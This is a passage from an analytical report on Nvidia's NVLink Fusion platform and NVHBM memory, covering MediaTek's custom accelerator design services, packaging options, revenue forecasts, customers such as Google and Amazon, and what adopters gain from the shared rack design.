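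Building one design at three companies may be difficult. Shaik (2026), in *Samsung has an advantage over its rivals to supply NVHBM chips*, writes that Samsung can make the base die in its own factories, whereas SK hynix and Micron depend on outside manufacturers such as TSMC. Engineers would have to adapt the fast link to each manufacturing process, as with the SerDes in the NVLink Fusion chiplet. Nvidia may therefore need at least two versions of its base die, each with its own tests, unless one factory makes all the base dies.

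Shaik also reports that Nvidia wants stacks of eight memory dies instead of twelve, running at up to 18 gigabits per second. He gives no source for this, and neither Nvidia nor Samsung has confirmed it. If it is true, customers would get more speed but less capacity. A stack of eight would hold 32 gigabytes if it used the same dies as a 48-gigabyte stack of twelve, so an accelerator with eight stacks would have 256 gigabytes instead of 384. The trillion-parameter model would then need four accelerators instead of three just to fit. Nvidia has not published a capacity for NVHBM.

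The first partner, Amazon's Annapurna Labs, has not said which chip will use NVHBM. Counterpoint Research and StorageReview's *NVIDIA NVHBM Moves the Memory Controller Into the HBM Stack* both connect the memory with Trainium4, but Nvidia's announcement describes Trainium4 only as the first chip with NVLink Fusion. It quotes Nafea Bshara, an Annapurna Labs vice president, on the benefit of the memory work to "future AWS infrastructure designs".

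Amazon's latest figures also suggest that Trainium4 does not need NVHBM. On 1 December 2026, Haranas reported that the chip would have five times the memory bandwidth of Trainium3 and twice the capacity. Amazon lists Trainium3 at 4.9 terabytes per second and 144 gigabytes, so Trainium4 should have about 24.5 terabytes per second and 288 gigabytes. With the eight stacks that Patel and colleagues expect, each stack would need 3.1 terabytes per second, less than Samsung's HBM4E provides. With six stacks, each would need 4.1 terabytes per second and 48 gigabytes. SK hynix's samples provide about 4 terabytes per second and 48 gigabytes (Mujtaba, 2026, *SK Hynix Previews HBM4E Memory at Computex*). Amazon could still choose NVHBM to save area or power, but a later Trainium chip seems a more likely first user.

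Nvidia has given no delivery date for NVHBM and has not said which of its GPUs will use it first. TechRadar expects ordinary HBM4E to ship in volume in 2027 and thinks NVHBM may follow well after that. HardverFokusz reports that Samsung's HBM4E passed Nvidia's tests in late September 2026, although Samsung had not confirmed it. Samsung makes the base die for that product itself, so the result does not show that Nvidia's base die is ready.

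### Whether MediaTek's customers must use it

Neither Nvidia nor MediaTek has said publicly whether a customer that builds an NVLink Fusion chip with MediaTek must use NVHBM or can use ordinary HBM. Their joint release lists NVHBM among the technologies the platform "brings together", along with the NVLink chiplet, which is required for an XPU, and NVLink-C2C, which is optional. The companies also say customers can "tailor" memory to their workloads, which could mean choosing between the two kinds of memory or only choosing how many NVHBM stacks to buy.

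NVLink Fusion customers can probably still use ordinary HBM. The platform existed for fifteen months before Nvidia added NVHBM, and most of its other parts are optional. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia custom 'NVHBM' promises 30% higher bandwidth* also describes NVHBM as a building block for Nvidia's custom-chip partners, not as a replacement for ordinary HBM. A customer that chose ordinary HBM could use MediaTek's own memory subsystem designs.

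The customer needs an answer early, because the two kinds of memory need different compute dies. A die for ordinary HBM contains a controller and the wide JEDEC interface, while a die for NVHBM has only Nvidia's narrow link. If NVHBM arrived late, a company that had designed for it would have to lay out the die again before it could use standard stacks. It would have to fit in the controller and the wide interface, perhaps by removing some of the compute units that NVHBM had made room for.

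## What MediaTek designs and supplies, and for whom

Before circuit layout begins, the customer and MediaTek make several choices, including whether to use NVHBM or ordinary HBM. MediaTek then turns the customer's design into a finished package, using parts from Nvidia, memory makers and other suppliers. Neither MediaTek nor Nvidia has published in detail how the work is divided, so the account below is based on their August release and common practice in the chip industry.

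### One accelerator from specification to rack

A cloud company that wants a chip for generating text would start with a feasibility study, which MediaTek describes as a joint assessment of performance, power, cost and time to market. The customer brings its models and a goal, such as 100 tokens a second for each user, and MediaTek estimates how big, hot and expensive a chip would have to be to meet it. For an NVLink Fusion chip, the customer and MediaTek also decide where the chiplet will sit, which memory the compute die will use and whether the host link will be NVLink-C2C or PCIe. They need the chiplet's dimensions, power requirements and message format from Nvidia by this stage.

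The customer's engineers describe the compute units in a hardware description language, which is like a programming language for circuits. MediaTek can supply the designs around those units. MediaTek's *Demystifying Custom Silicon in the Data Center* lists memory interfaces, input/output chiplets and the compute die as parts of the chips the company designs for customers. Engineers then test the combined design in simulation, where an error takes days to fix rather than the months it would take in finished silicon.

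MediaTek does most of the physical design. Its engineers also adjust the circuits and TSMC's manufacturing process to suit each other. MediaTek (2026) emphasized this practice, called design-technology co-optimization, in its July earnings remarks. For example, standard cells, the small ready-made blocks of a chip, come in different heights. Tall cells switch faster, while short ones save space and power, so an engineer may use tall cells only in the paths that limit the clock speed. After tape-out, TSMC needs several months to make the wafers.

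The package also needs HBM stacks, Nvidia's chiplet and a substrate, which is a small many-layered board under the dies. MediaTek offers to coordinate the supply of memory and substrates. This matters because a package can't be completed if any part is missing. With eight HBM stacks in each accelerator, an order for 100,000 accelerators needs 800,000 stacks. If the memory maker delivers 5% too few, MediaTek can ship only 95,000 accelerators, and the other 5,000 sets of expensive dies stay in storage. The August release does not specify whether MediaTek or the customer buys the chiplets from Nvidia.

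After TSMC or Intel joins the dies and memory in one package, bring-up (the first powered tests) begins. If two accelerators fail to exchange data, the cause could be the customer's message logic, the UCIe circuit on the compute die, the wiring in the package or Nvidia's chiplet. If the compute die is at fault, a corrected one would take months and probably cost tens of millions of dollars. Customers therefore have reason to settle in the contract who pays for a fault between two companies' parts.

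The customer, or a manufacturer it hires, then mounts the packages on boards and installs them in MGX racks with Nvidia's switches. In its post about d-Matrix, Nvidia says that in such a project it provides the interconnect, rack architecture, software and supply chain, while the partner concentrates on its silicon. That description omits the design house, which does most of the work of turning a chip's architecture into a working package.

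### MediaTek's own technology

MediaTek made its July remarks a month before the Nvidia announcement and did not mention NVLink Fusion in them, so they are a useful list of what the company can sell without it.

MediaTek's offerings include "pre-validated" subsystems for memory, input/output and connectivity. A memory subsystem, for instance, would combine a controller and a PHY that MediaTek has already tested together, so the customer doesn't have to buy them separately and risk finding out late that they don't work together. Nvidia promises much the same for its own parts. MediaTek says its subsystems shorten development but does not say by how much.

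MediaTek offers a SerDes that carries 224 gigabits per second and is developing one that carries 448. Error correction and other overhead take up about a tenth of the raw rate, so engineers also call the faster version 400G. The 448-gigabit version would need roughly as many wires as Nvidia's 200-gigabit SerDes, which uses each pair of wires in both directions at once.

Signals lose more power in copper the faster they change. MediaTek plans to use co-packaged copper, in which the cable plugs into the accelerator's package so that the signal never crosses the circuit board. Based on the losses per inch in the Hot Chips tutorial for about 200 gigabits per second, a signal keeps 5% of its power after 10 inches of circuit board, compared with 46% to 65% after 10 inches of cable.

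For longer distances, MediaTek offers co-packaged optics built on COUPE, a TSMC platform that stacks an electronic die on a photonic one. Optical links can reach up to 500 meters, according to MediaTek's *From Silicon to Scale*. At Computex 2026, MediaTek (2026) presented optics that carry up to 400 gigabits per second on each fiber. An accelerator with 1.8 terabytes per second in each direction would need 36 such fibers to send and 36 to receive. MediaTek also has cables based on microLEDs, tiny lights that each carry data fairly slowly, but many run in parallel. It developed the cables with Microsoft, according to Futurum's *MediaTek Analyst Day 2026* (2026).

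MediaTek's 3.5D packaging combines two older methods, 2.5D packaging (such as CoWoS), which places dies side by side, and 3D packaging, which stacks them. A 3.5D package holds several stacks side by side. A designer could put compute units on upper dies made with the newest process, and on-chip memory on cheaper dies below. The package can hold far more silicon than the roughly 850 square millimeters of a single die, but cooling is harder because heat from the lower dies has to pass through the upper ones.

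MediaTek also designs for EMIB-T, Intel's alternative to CoWoS. Intel embeds small silicon bridges in the substrate where two dies meet, instead of placing a layer under all the dies. This uses less silicon and suits very large packages. The "T" refers to vertical wires through the bridges, which help deliver power to the dies above. A customer that can use Intel's packaging depends less on TSMC's supply of CoWoS.

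EMIB-T's drawback is its shorter record in large accelerators. In August, DIGITIMES's *英特爾EMIB良率達標 聯發科第2代ASIC產品2028準時量產* (2026) identified Intel as MediaTek's packaging partner and reported that the yield, the share of packages that work, had reached a very good level. MediaTek's prepared remarks give no percentage. Investors evidently still had doubts in October, when executives had to address rumors about EMIB yields on the earnings call, according to *MediaTek pins second ASIC project and customer to 2028* (Liu, 2026).

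The August release does not address whether Nvidia has tested its NVLink Fusion chiplet with both packaging methods, CoWoS and EMIB-T. Intel belongs to the NVLink Fusion program, so support for EMIB-T is plausible. If Nvidia has tested only CoWoS, a customer that chooses EMIB-T will have to do more of the validation itself.

### Where Nvidia's parts replace MediaTek's

Much of what Nvidia supplies does the same job as something MediaTek already makes or is developing.

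| Job | MediaTek's version | Nvidia's version |
|---|---|---|
| Scale-up ports | 224G SerDes, later 448G | NVLink Fusion chiplet |
| Links beyond the package | Co-packaged copper and optics | NVLink cables or Nvidia photonics |
| Memory control | Memory subsystem | NVHBM, if the customer uses it |
| Host link | PCIe Gen 7 | NVLink-C2C, if the customer uses it |
| Connection between dies | UCIe, or MediaTek's own MLink | UCIe on the chiplet's side only |
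| Rack | Rack-level integration | MGX |
| Physical design and package integration | MediaTek's service | None |
| Supply of memory and substrates | MediaTek's service | Part of the joint offer |

MediaTek's role in the platform has narrowed since 2025. When it joined, MediaTek cited its SerDes, optical, die-to-die and memory designs as reasons to choose it for an NVLink Fusion chip. But Nvidia's chiplet already contained the SerDes for the scale-up links, and in August 2026 Nvidia added its own memory and optics. MediaTek can still supply the UCIe circuit on the compute die, ports for PCIe or Ethernet, and, if the customer chooses ordinary HBM, the memory subsystem.

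MediaTek's and Nvidia's work overlaps most obviously in the rack. *From Silicon to Scale* presents MediaTek as one of the few companies that deliver everything from the chip to the complete rack. ABI Research's *MediaTek Analyst Day 2026* (2026) found that MediaTek now treats the rack, rather than the server, as the basic unit of computing. In an NVLink Fusion project, Nvidia has already designed most of the rack, so MediaTek's experience is useful mainly for the customer's boards, power delivery and cooling.

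The remaining work is substantial. Few companies can lay out a very large chip on a 2-nanometer process, package it with another supplier's memory and get enough of every part to build it in volume. But this work may be less profitable than selling circuit designs. In a hypothetical example, MediaTek sells a package for $10,000 that costs it $5,500, for a gross profit of $4,500. Its own interfaces account for $2,000 of the price and cost $900 to make. If it instead buys $2,000 worth of Nvidia parts and passes them on at cost, revenue stays the same but gross profit falls to $3,400, about a quarter less. MediaTek would also save some development cost, but investors can't judge how good the arrangement is for the company from revenue alone.

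Nvidia's parts also help MediaTek compete with Broadcom and Marvell. Futurum describes MediaTek as an insurgent in a market where those two have long supplied the connections between chips. A customer that gets its scale-up SerDes from Nvidia has less reason to care which design house has the best SerDes. But Alchip and GUC can offer the same chiplet, so MediaTek has to compete with them on engineering quality, price and access to manufacturing capacity.

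IEEE ComSoc reports that the brokerage Yuanta sees NVLink Fusion as the most consequential part of the Nvidia deal because MediaTek could design custom chips for its clients and connect them directly to Nvidia's infrastructure. That view is reasonable if the platform brings in customers MediaTek would not otherwise win. It is less convincing for a customer that would have hired MediaTek anyway, since MediaTek would then supply less of the chip.

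Tsai promised that MediaTek would keep investing in its own custom chips, interconnect designs and advanced packaging because AI customers' needs vary, according to 三立新聞網's *黃仁勳、蔡力行同台受訪秀兄弟情！相識25年 砸1107億合作「十年藍圖」* (2026), a Taiwanese report on his joint Bloomberg interview with Huang. That investment makes commercial sense because MediaTek's largest accelerator program does not appear to use NVLink.

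### The business after the October 2026 call

MediaTek began shipping its first AI accelerator in September 2026, slightly ahead of the fourth-quarter production start it had announced in July. Tsai said on the 30 October earnings call that the program would bring in $2.5 billion in the fourth quarter (Reuters, *Chip designer MediaTek says AI demand growth will continue ‘for sure’*, 2026). *MediaTek’s Q3’26 financial results* (Blackwood, 2026) reports a forecast of about $16 billion for 2027.

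MediaTek's forecasts for AI accelerator revenue have risen quickly. In 2025, the company expected $1 billion for all of 2026, according to Reuters' *Taiwan's MediaTek targets billions in AI accelerator chip revenue by 2027* (2025). By April 2026, it expected about $2 billion in the fourth quarter alone, according to Futurum's *MediaTek Q1 FY 2026 Earnings Driven by AI ASIC Ramp Visibility* (2026).

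| Earnings call | Forecast for 2026 | Forecast for 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $1 billion | Multiple billions |
| April 2026 | About $2 billion in the fourth quarter | Multiple billions; 10–15% of the market |
| July 2026 | More than $2 billion from data centers | 15–20% of an $80 billion market, or $12–16 billion |
| October 2026 | $2.5 billion in the fourth quarter | About $16 billion, or 20% of the market |

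To reach $16 billion in 2027, the program has to average $4 billion a quarter, 60% more than the $2.5 billion MediaTek expects in the fourth quarter of 2026. Demand does not seem to be the main obstacle. EconoTimes' *MediaTek Expects US$2.5 Billion From First AI Accelerator Program in Q4 2026* (2026) reports that MediaTek was still working with suppliers to secure more capacity.

Securing parts takes a lot of cash. MediaTek's inventories rose by 56% in three months to NT$153.5 billion (about $4.8 billion). Blackwood notes that MediaTek did not explain the increase in its remarks, but thinks it suggests the company is preparing for the accelerator. MediaTek also raised $3.9 billion in August by selling convertible bonds to buyers including Nvidia and Google's parent, Alphabet. Tsai said the money had made MediaTek better able to secure critical components.

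Blackwood estimates that the accelerator program's $2.5 billion is about 37% of the revenue MediaTek forecasts for the fourth quarter. MediaTek expects a company-wide gross margin of about 45% that quarter, compared with 46.3% in the third. If its other products keep the third-quarter margin, the accelerator's would be about 43%. This rough estimate suggests that the chip earns nearly as much gross profit per dollar of sales as the rest of the business, but MediaTek allows 1.5 percentage points either way on its forecast, which would put the accelerator's margin anywhere from 39% to 47%.

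MediaTek expects high-volume production of the main customer's next chip in the first quarter of 2028. Liu reports that executives denied rumors of a delay. In August, *MediaTek’s AI ASICs growth to offset smartphone weakness* (Ansari, 2026) reported analysts' consensus forecast of NT$1.4 trillion in custom AI chip revenue for 2028, up from NT$535 billion in 2027. At the exchange rate MediaTek uses for its latest forecast, those figures are about $44 billion and $17 billion. The 2027 estimate is close to MediaTek's own, but MediaTek has not given detailed guidance for 2028.

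### Google and its own network

MediaTek describes its main customer only as a major US cloud provider, but analysts identify it as Google. TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm, says observers widely believe MediaTek's two chips belong to the eighth and ninth generations of Google's accelerators, called tensor processing units (TPUs).

Citi also thinks MediaTek is well placed for the tenth-generation TPU and that its orders extend beyond 2029, according to 三立新聞網's *訂單奔2029年！外資點名「這IC大廠」卡位TPU v10大單 目標價至6800元* (2026). TrendForce cites a report that this generation will move to 400G or 448G SerDes, and that MediaTek could compete with Broadcom for future TPU orders if it validates its own design on time. MediaTek's 448G SerDes could therefore be worth more in a TPU than in an NVLink Fusion chip, where Nvidia's chiplet would do the same job.

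TPUs use their own scale-up network, Google's Inter-Chip Interconnect, which works quite differently from NVLink. In TPU v4, for example, each chip connects to six neighbors in a three-dimensional torus, a grid whose opposite edges are also connected. Data can pass through the chips in between, so Google doesn't have to wire every chip to every other. In a 16 × 16 × 16 grid of 4,096 chips, data may need up to 24 steps to reach its destination. Optical switches with movable mirrors can rearrange the connections between blocks of the grid, but they don't forward individual messages by address as an NVLink switch does.

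Google would therefore have to change its chips, racks, switches and communication software to use NVLink Fusion. It has little reason to do so after building these systems for several generations. EconoTimes notes that Alphabet began recording revenue from sales of TPU systems in the second quarter of 2026, which makes it a more direct competitor of Nvidia. Google was not among the 16 partners Nvidia listed in September.

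MediaTek's current accelerator revenue is not evidence of demand for NVLink Fusion. If the analysts are right about the customer, neither the $2.5 billion nor the $16 billion depends on Nvidia's network. The TPU program shows that MediaTek can take a large accelerator through design and into production, which should reassure companies considering MediaTek for an NVLink Fusion chip. The fourth quarter will show whether it can also deliver the volumes it has promised.

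### The other customer

MediaTek has won another customer besides the one analysts identify as Google. TelecomLead's *MediaTek Q3 2026 Revenue Rises 18.3% to NT$168 Billion* (2026) reports that MediaTek expects initial revenue from this customer in 2028 but did not disclose the customer's name, the contract's value or the expected volume.

Neither MediaTek nor Nvidia has publicly tied this or any other MediaTek data-center customer to NVLink Fusion. Reports on the October call mention the platform only as one of MediaTek's options. Blackwood writes that MediaTek connects custom accelerators to NVLink through the platform and also supports UALink, which uses Ethernet's physical signaling. The unnamed customer could use either one, or its own network, as Google does.

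The 2028 date doesn't establish whether the other customer's chip will use NVLink Fusion. EconoTimes, citing Taiwan's *Commercial Times*, reports that the ninth-generation TPU will first tape out in January 2027, a little over a year before MediaTek expects volume production. If the other customer's chip follows a similar schedule and first brings in revenue in 2028, it would probably tape out in 2027. That would leave time to include the NVLink Fusion chiplet, which MediaTek has offered since May 2025, but less time to design around NVHBM.

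A customer that started a new design after the August 2026 announcement would probably take longer. If it needed 12 to 18 months to reach tape-out and another 12 to 14 to reach volume production, its chip would arrive between late 2028 and mid-2029.

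## What a customer saves by using the platform

A customer that began designing in autumn 2026 might wait until 2029 for its chip, even with a ready-made network and rack. Nvidia and MediaTek argue that it would wait longer and pay more if it had to develop those parts too. Lilly (2026) reports in *NVIDIA’s $3.5B MediaTek Deal Supercharges NVLink Fusion For Custom AI Chips* that MediaTek can offer its clients simpler development, better performance and an earlier launch. Nvidia also cites lower development costs, established suppliers, and one rack design for GPUs and XPUs. All these gains were still forecasts in early December 2026, because no XPU with Nvidia's chiplet had publicly shipped and nobody had published a measurement of one.

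### Development time

In its December 2025 post on Trainium4, Nvidia wrote that besides the chip, a cloud company has to develop a scale-up network, scale-out and storage networks, and a rack with its trays, cooling, power and management software. It said this can take years. An NVLink Fusion customer avoids most of that work, but it still has to design the chip, connect Nvidia's chiplet, build its own boards and write a compiler.

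Separate teams can develop the chip and the rack at the same time, so a customer using the platform launches earlier by less than the time the avoided work would have taken. The chip takes 24 to 32 months on the earlier estimate. If the network and rack would take 24 months, they would be ready no later than the chip, and the platform would save no time. If they would take 36 months, it would save 4 to 12 months.

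The lower risk of late problems may matter more to a customer than the months the platform saves. Some faults in a new network appear only when a full rack runs real workloads. Owners of Nvidia GPUs have already run into many of the faults in Nvidia's switches and cables, so engineers whose rack of custom accelerators is failing can check their own chip and software first.

Adopters agree with Nvidia that the platform saves time, but they give no figures. CC Lee of Annapurna Labs told Nvidia that the proven NVL72 rack design helps with time to market, and Sid Sheth, d-Matrix's chief executive, spoke to Nvidia about a "faster, lower-risk path". Both were describing systems their companies had not finished.

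Amazon began offering Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks on 1 December 2026, and Haranas reports that Amazon expects Trainium4 systems to start reaching production in the second half of 2027. If those systems use NVLink, Amazon's chip will reach the same generation of rack 7 to 13 months after Nvidia's GPUs. This gap is only a loose check on the time saved, because it doesn't show how long Amazon would have needed with a rack of its own.

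Vince Hu, who runs MediaTek's data-center business, describes a different saving in the Nvidia post of August 2026: a customer can install racks of Nvidia GPUs first and develop its XPU on a separate schedule. Suppose a company finishes a hall for 100 racks in January, but its XPU is delayed until July. A hall that suits only the XPU would stand empty for six months. If the hall were built for MGX racks, the company could install GPUs instead, provided it could get 7,200 of them at short notice. This is probably the best argument about time, since builders have to settle power, cooling and floor plans long before anyone knows when a new chip will work.

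### Engineering cost

Nvidia also says in its post on Trainium4 that developing a rack-scale system can cost billions of dollars, but it gives no breakdown. This cost matters more when a company builds fewer accelerators. If a company spent $2 billion, the development cost would be $2,000 per accelerator for a million accelerators and $20,000 for 100,000. The higher figure is twice the price of the whole package in the earlier example of MediaTek's margins.

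Nvidia's prices reduce the saving, and they are not public. If its parts cost $3,000 more per accelerator than the alternatives, the company with a million accelerators would lose $1 billion by choosing NVLink Fusion, while the company with 100,000 would save $1.7 billion. Amazon is closer to the first case, since Converge Digest reports that Amazon's clusters can grow to a million Trainium chips.

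The example overstates the saving from Nvidia's platform, because few companies would spend $2 billion on a first rack. They would more likely buy switches from another supplier and pay MediaTek or a server maker to design the rack around them, so the actual saving is the difference between two suppliers' offers. The platform also does not reduce the cost of the compute design, the compiler or the kernels, although validated NVHBM could spare a customer some of the work of qualifying memory from several makers.

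### A ready supply chain

Nvidia counts dozens of suppliers and hundreds of thousands of components in a full rack system, and one late part can delay the whole system. NVLink Fusion customers can order from companies that already make these parts for NVL72 racks.

The most concrete support for these savings comes from Jack Luoh of Quanta, a server manufacturer. He told Nvidia that Quanta was close to fully automating the assembly of Vera Rubin systems and that XPUs with NVLink Fusion could use most of the same investment. Quanta would profit from such orders, but Luoh is in a position to know, because the XPU systems would use the same racks and switch trays as Vera Rubin. The compute trays would still need new boards and tests.

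Most of the parts in shortest supply are inside the chip package, and the rack's suppliers can't help a customer get them. The customer still needs wafers, HBM, substrates and packaging capacity, either through MediaTek or on its own. Because it shares suppliers with Nvidia, it also competes with orders for Nvidia's GPU systems when parts run short.

### A proven network

Nvidia claims that connecting 72 accelerators in one domain gives up to three times the performance and revenue in inference (running a trained model for users). According to a footnote in its post, Nvidia compared a GB200 NVL72 with a group of eight B200 GPUs, both with fifth-generation NVLink and NVLink switches. The result therefore measures the effect of domain size, and a customer that could get another 72-accelerator network shouldn't expect a threefold gain from choosing NVLink.

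Amazon already has networks of that size. SemiAnalysis, the research firm that publishes Patel and colleagues' work, describes two switched Trainium3 systems, an air-cooled one with two groups of 32 chips and a liquid-cooled one with two groups of 72. Chen, Shan and Gao (2026) report in *AWS Challenger* that Trainium3 generates tokens at or below the cost of Nvidia's GB300. An experienced company can therefore compete without NVLink, but the result doesn't show which network is better, because Chen and colleagues credit both Amazon's cheap supply chain and the chip's design.

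NVLink has a longer record in large racks than the open alternatives. Nvidia went further in August 2026, calling it "the only proven, purpose-built scale-up networking fabric for AI factories". That is too strong, because many generations of TPU have run on Google's own network. But an outside chip designer can't buy Google's network, so the claim is partly right for a new customer. NVLink's record comes from Nvidia's switches, cables and GPUs, and doesn't yet cover the chiplet or the XPU's software.

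### One rack for GPUs and XPUs

Amazon had already installed MGX racks at scale for Nvidia GPUs when it adopted NVLink Fusion, and Nvidia expected that using a common design for Amazon's own chips would simplify deployment and management. ServeTheHome also said Amazon would benefit from having a similar rack for both kinds of chip. With one design, an operator can stock the same power shelves and coolant distribution units, train technicians once, and put either kind of rack in the same place. Matt Garman, head of Amazon's cloud business, said more generally that the technology would bring new capabilities and help customers innovate faster.

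Nvidia also says that operators can easily change the mix of GPU and XPU systems as their needs change. This is true of floor space, pipes and power, as long as the XPU rack stays within the same limits. It is only partly true of the work the racks do, because GPU programs don't run on an XPU. A cloud company that replaces GPU racks with XPU racks also has to move its users to new software or find different users. An operator with only XPUs gets little from a common rack design until it wants GPUs as well.

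### Which kind of customer gains more

The table lists what two customers would have to design and qualify without the platform. One is a cloud company that runs Nvidia racks and has its own chip team, and the other is a model developer ordering its first accelerator.

| Part | Cloud company | Model developer |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | Choose a switch chip and test it with its accelerator, as it has done before | Do the same with newly hired engineers, or leave it to a design house |
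| Links | License a SerDes and adapt earlier cabling | License a SerDes and design the cabling from nothing |
| Rack | Revise its latest rack | Commission a first rack from a server maker |
| Cooling | Extend the liquid cooling it already operates | Find a data center with liquid cooling that will accept an unfamiliar rack |
| Management software | Add the new chip to existing tools | Build or buy tools for monitoring, updates and faults |

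The model developer gains more than the cloud company because it avoids work it has never done and has fewer accelerators over which to spread the cost of that work. It should also find a data center more easily, because operators that host Nvidia's racks already know how much power and cooling the racks need. The cloud company already has the skills to do the work itself, so it mainly gains flexibility, which is valuable at its scale.

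The developer's project is still riskier than the cloud company's. A first XPU can fail because its architecture suits last year's models or because its compiler is late, and NVLink Fusion prevents neither problem. A cloud company with a poor XPU can put more GPUs in the same racks and sell those, but a developer that counted on its own chip for cheaper tokens would have to go back to buying or renting GPUs.

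### Splitting one request between GPUs and XPUs

A data center with both kinds of chip can use them for different stages of the same request. In the first stage, called prefill, the model processes the whole prompt at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic. In the second, called decode, it generates the answer one token at a time, and memory bandwidth limits the speed, as HotHardware notes.

d-Matrix (2026) gives AI coding as an example. Nvidia GPUs would process the prompt, including the user's files, and d-Matrix's Raptor XPUs would write the answer. Raptor suits the second job because it stacks DRAM beneath the compute logic for more bandwidth, as Knight (2026) describes in *Raptor chip stacks 3D DRAM to tackle inference memory limits*.

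The main thing that has to cross between them is the running record of the conversation, which engineers call the KV cache. It holds two sets of numbers, keys and values, for every token at every layer. In Llama 3 70B, a token adds about 328 kilobytes (80 layers × 2,048 numbers × 2 bytes), so a prompt of 30,000 tokens produces a cache of 9.8 gigabytes. The steps are:

1. The GPUs process the prompt. This takes about 4.2 quadrillion operations (2 × 70 billion parameters × 30,000 tokens), or 0.84 seconds at an assumed 5 quadrillion per second.
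2. They send the cache to the XPUs over the scale-out network. One link of 1.6 terabits per second needs 49 milliseconds, and the GPUs can hide most of that by sending each layer's share as soon as it is ready.
3. The XPUs generate the answer from their own copy of the model. At 100 tokens a second, a 1,000-token answer takes 10 seconds.
4. When the user replies, the GPUs need the cache for the tokens that the XPUs generated. That is 0.33 gigabytes, which takes less than 2 milliseconds to send back if the GPUs have kept the rest.

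The network is fast enough, and most of the difficulty is in the software. The GPUs and XPUs need a common number format and a common way to divide the cache among chips. If the GPUs store the cache in 8-bit numbers across eight chips and the XPUs use 16-bit numbers across 72, software has to convert and rearrange it. Nvidia's Dynamo and NIXL can coordinate the stages and move the data, but the XPU maker will probably have to add support for its own memory. The operator also has to store a copy of the model on each kind of chip.

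The reverse arrangement would suit an XPU with many matrix units and modest memory. A company that summarizes legal files might send in 100,000 tokens and get back 300. Its XPUs could do the heavy arithmetic on the files, and GPUs with faster memory could generate the summaries. Moving the 33-gigabyte cache from XPU to GPU would take 164 milliseconds over one link.

Nvidia's wording doesn't make clear whether GPUs and XPUs can share one NVLink domain. One Nvidia post describes the chiplet as a way of "scaling up NVIDIA plus semi-custom ASIC hybrid infrastructure", which could mean a mixed domain. The more specific descriptions all suggest separate domains. Nvidia's 2025 slides label the accelerator in a custom rack "Rubin/XPU", apparently as alternatives, and its August 2026 post on NVHBM says the chiplet joins all the XPUs in a rack. StorageReview's *d-Matrix Raptor XPUs Join NVIDIA MGX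 Racks Through NVLink Fusion* places the Raptor rack alongside a Vera Rubin NVL72. A customer should plan for separate racks in the same data center unless Nvidia confirms otherwise.

Separate racks add little delay when one kind of chip handles prefill and the other handles decode. NVLink, at 1.5 terabytes per second, would transfer the 9.8-gigabyte cache in under 7 milliseconds instead of 49, but a user waiting 10 seconds for an answer would not notice the difference. A shared NVLink domain would matter only if the two kinds of chip divided the work within each layer.

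Amazon provides some evidence that running prefill and decode on separate chips can speed up inference. On 1 December 2026 it introduced Trainium3SR, which pairs Trainium3 chips for prefill with a new Amazon decode chip that keeps its data in fast on-chip memory. Dotson (2026), in *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference and introduces advances*, reports that Amazon's Ergo model generates 400 tokens a second on Trainium3 alone and up to 2,200 on the combined system. The gain came from a specialized decode chip, so a customer with an ordinary HBM-based XPU shouldn't expect a similar increase.

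The same day, Nvidia and the chip company Cerebras announced that GB300 systems would handle prefill and Cerebras's CS-3 machines would handle decode, with Dynamo coordinating the two. Voltgrid News' *Cerebras-NVIDIA Collaboration* (2026) found no benchmarks, power figures or customers in the announcement. But the CS-3 is older than NVLink Fusion, which suggests that a company can divide the work between Nvidia's GPUs and its own accelerators without putting Nvidia's chiplet in the accelerators. NVLink Fusion makes the racks alike and gives the XPUs a fast network of their own.

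### How far the other adopters have got

Of the adopters in the table, only Amazon and d-Matrix have given dates for an XPU.

| Adopter | Product | Reason for adopting | Schedule | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Trainium4, an XPU | Earlier launch and simpler management beside GPUs | Production from the second half of 2027 | In development |
| d-Matrix | Raptor, an XPU | A faster, less risky route to full racks | Tape-out by the end of 2026, racks in the fourth quarter of 2027 | Not yet available |
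| Marvell | Design services for customers' XPUs | Another network to offer its customers | Set by each customer | Program partner |
| SiFive | RISC-V processor designs | A coherent link from CPUs to Nvidia GPUs | Customers' chips in 2027 at the earliest | Design stage |
| Fujitsu | MONAKA-X, a CPU | A fast link to Nvidia GPUs in a supercomputer | Around 2030 | Planned |

Amazon is the most important case because it could have done without Nvidia's help. In August, Nvidia repeated that Trainium4 would support NVLink Fusion, though Garman didn't mention NVLink in the December remarks that Haranas reports. Garman promised that Trainium4 would have ten times the computing speed of Trainium3 in 4-bit arithmetic, up from the target of at least six times that Converge Digest reported a year earlier. That improvement is in the chip itself, so a MediaTek customer can't use it to judge the network.

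D-Matrix is more like MediaTek's likely customers, since it is small and wants nearly the whole Nvidia rack. It has scheduled its first racks for about a year after tape-out, which is close to the usual time for a large chip to reach production. The platform may have saved d-Matrix from developing its own rack, but it hasn't sped up chip manufacturing, and a single design fix that requires a new die could push the launch into 2028. The company also says that hyperscalers and leading AI labs are evaluating Raptor. The chip had not taped out as of that September announcement, so they must have been working from simulations, test chips or d-Matrix's plans. D-Matrix also may not be an independent source for much longer, because Nvidia plans to invest in it, according to The Information's *Nvidia to Invest in Chip Rival d-Matrix as Its Challengers Choose Partnership*.

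SiFive and Fujitsu both design CPUs that connect to Nvidia's GPUs, so their cases offer little evidence of what an XPU customer would save. SiFive thinks its customers' chips are unlikely to reach the market before 2027, according to Particle.news' *SiFive Becomes First RISC-V IP Provider to Integrate Nvidia NVLink Fusion*. Fujitsu's MONAKA-X is for FugakuNEXT, a Japanese supercomputer, where Nvidia says it will work with the latest Nvidia GPUs. Neither product needs the NVLink Fusion chiplet. Marvell and MediaTek both offer the platform, but any chips depend on their customers.

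Newer adopters show interest in the platform but provide no results. In November, Rebellions chose the MGX rack for its R200 accelerator. Nvidia presented the project as a way to run Korean-designed chips and models in Korea, with government support, which is a reason of national policy as much as of cost. In Omura's *Why Connectivity is the New Frontier of AI Infrastructure*, Astera Labs reports "customer design wins" for custom NVLink Fusion products, meaning that customers have chosen its parts for future products, often years before buying any in volume. Apple is reportedly considering NVLink for AI servers based on its own M8 Ultra chip, but those servers would not arrive until 2029 (Shilov, 2026, *Apple eyes Nvidia NVLink to power its new custom M8 Ultra*).

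## Dependence on Nvidia, its investment, and the alternatives

A customer that puts Nvidia's chiplet in its accelerator will depend on Nvidia as long as it makes and runs that chip. It can choose its own CPUs and network cards, but NVLink is proprietary, and the chiplet and the switches come only from Nvidia. Nvidia also sells the GPUs that the customer hopes to replace.

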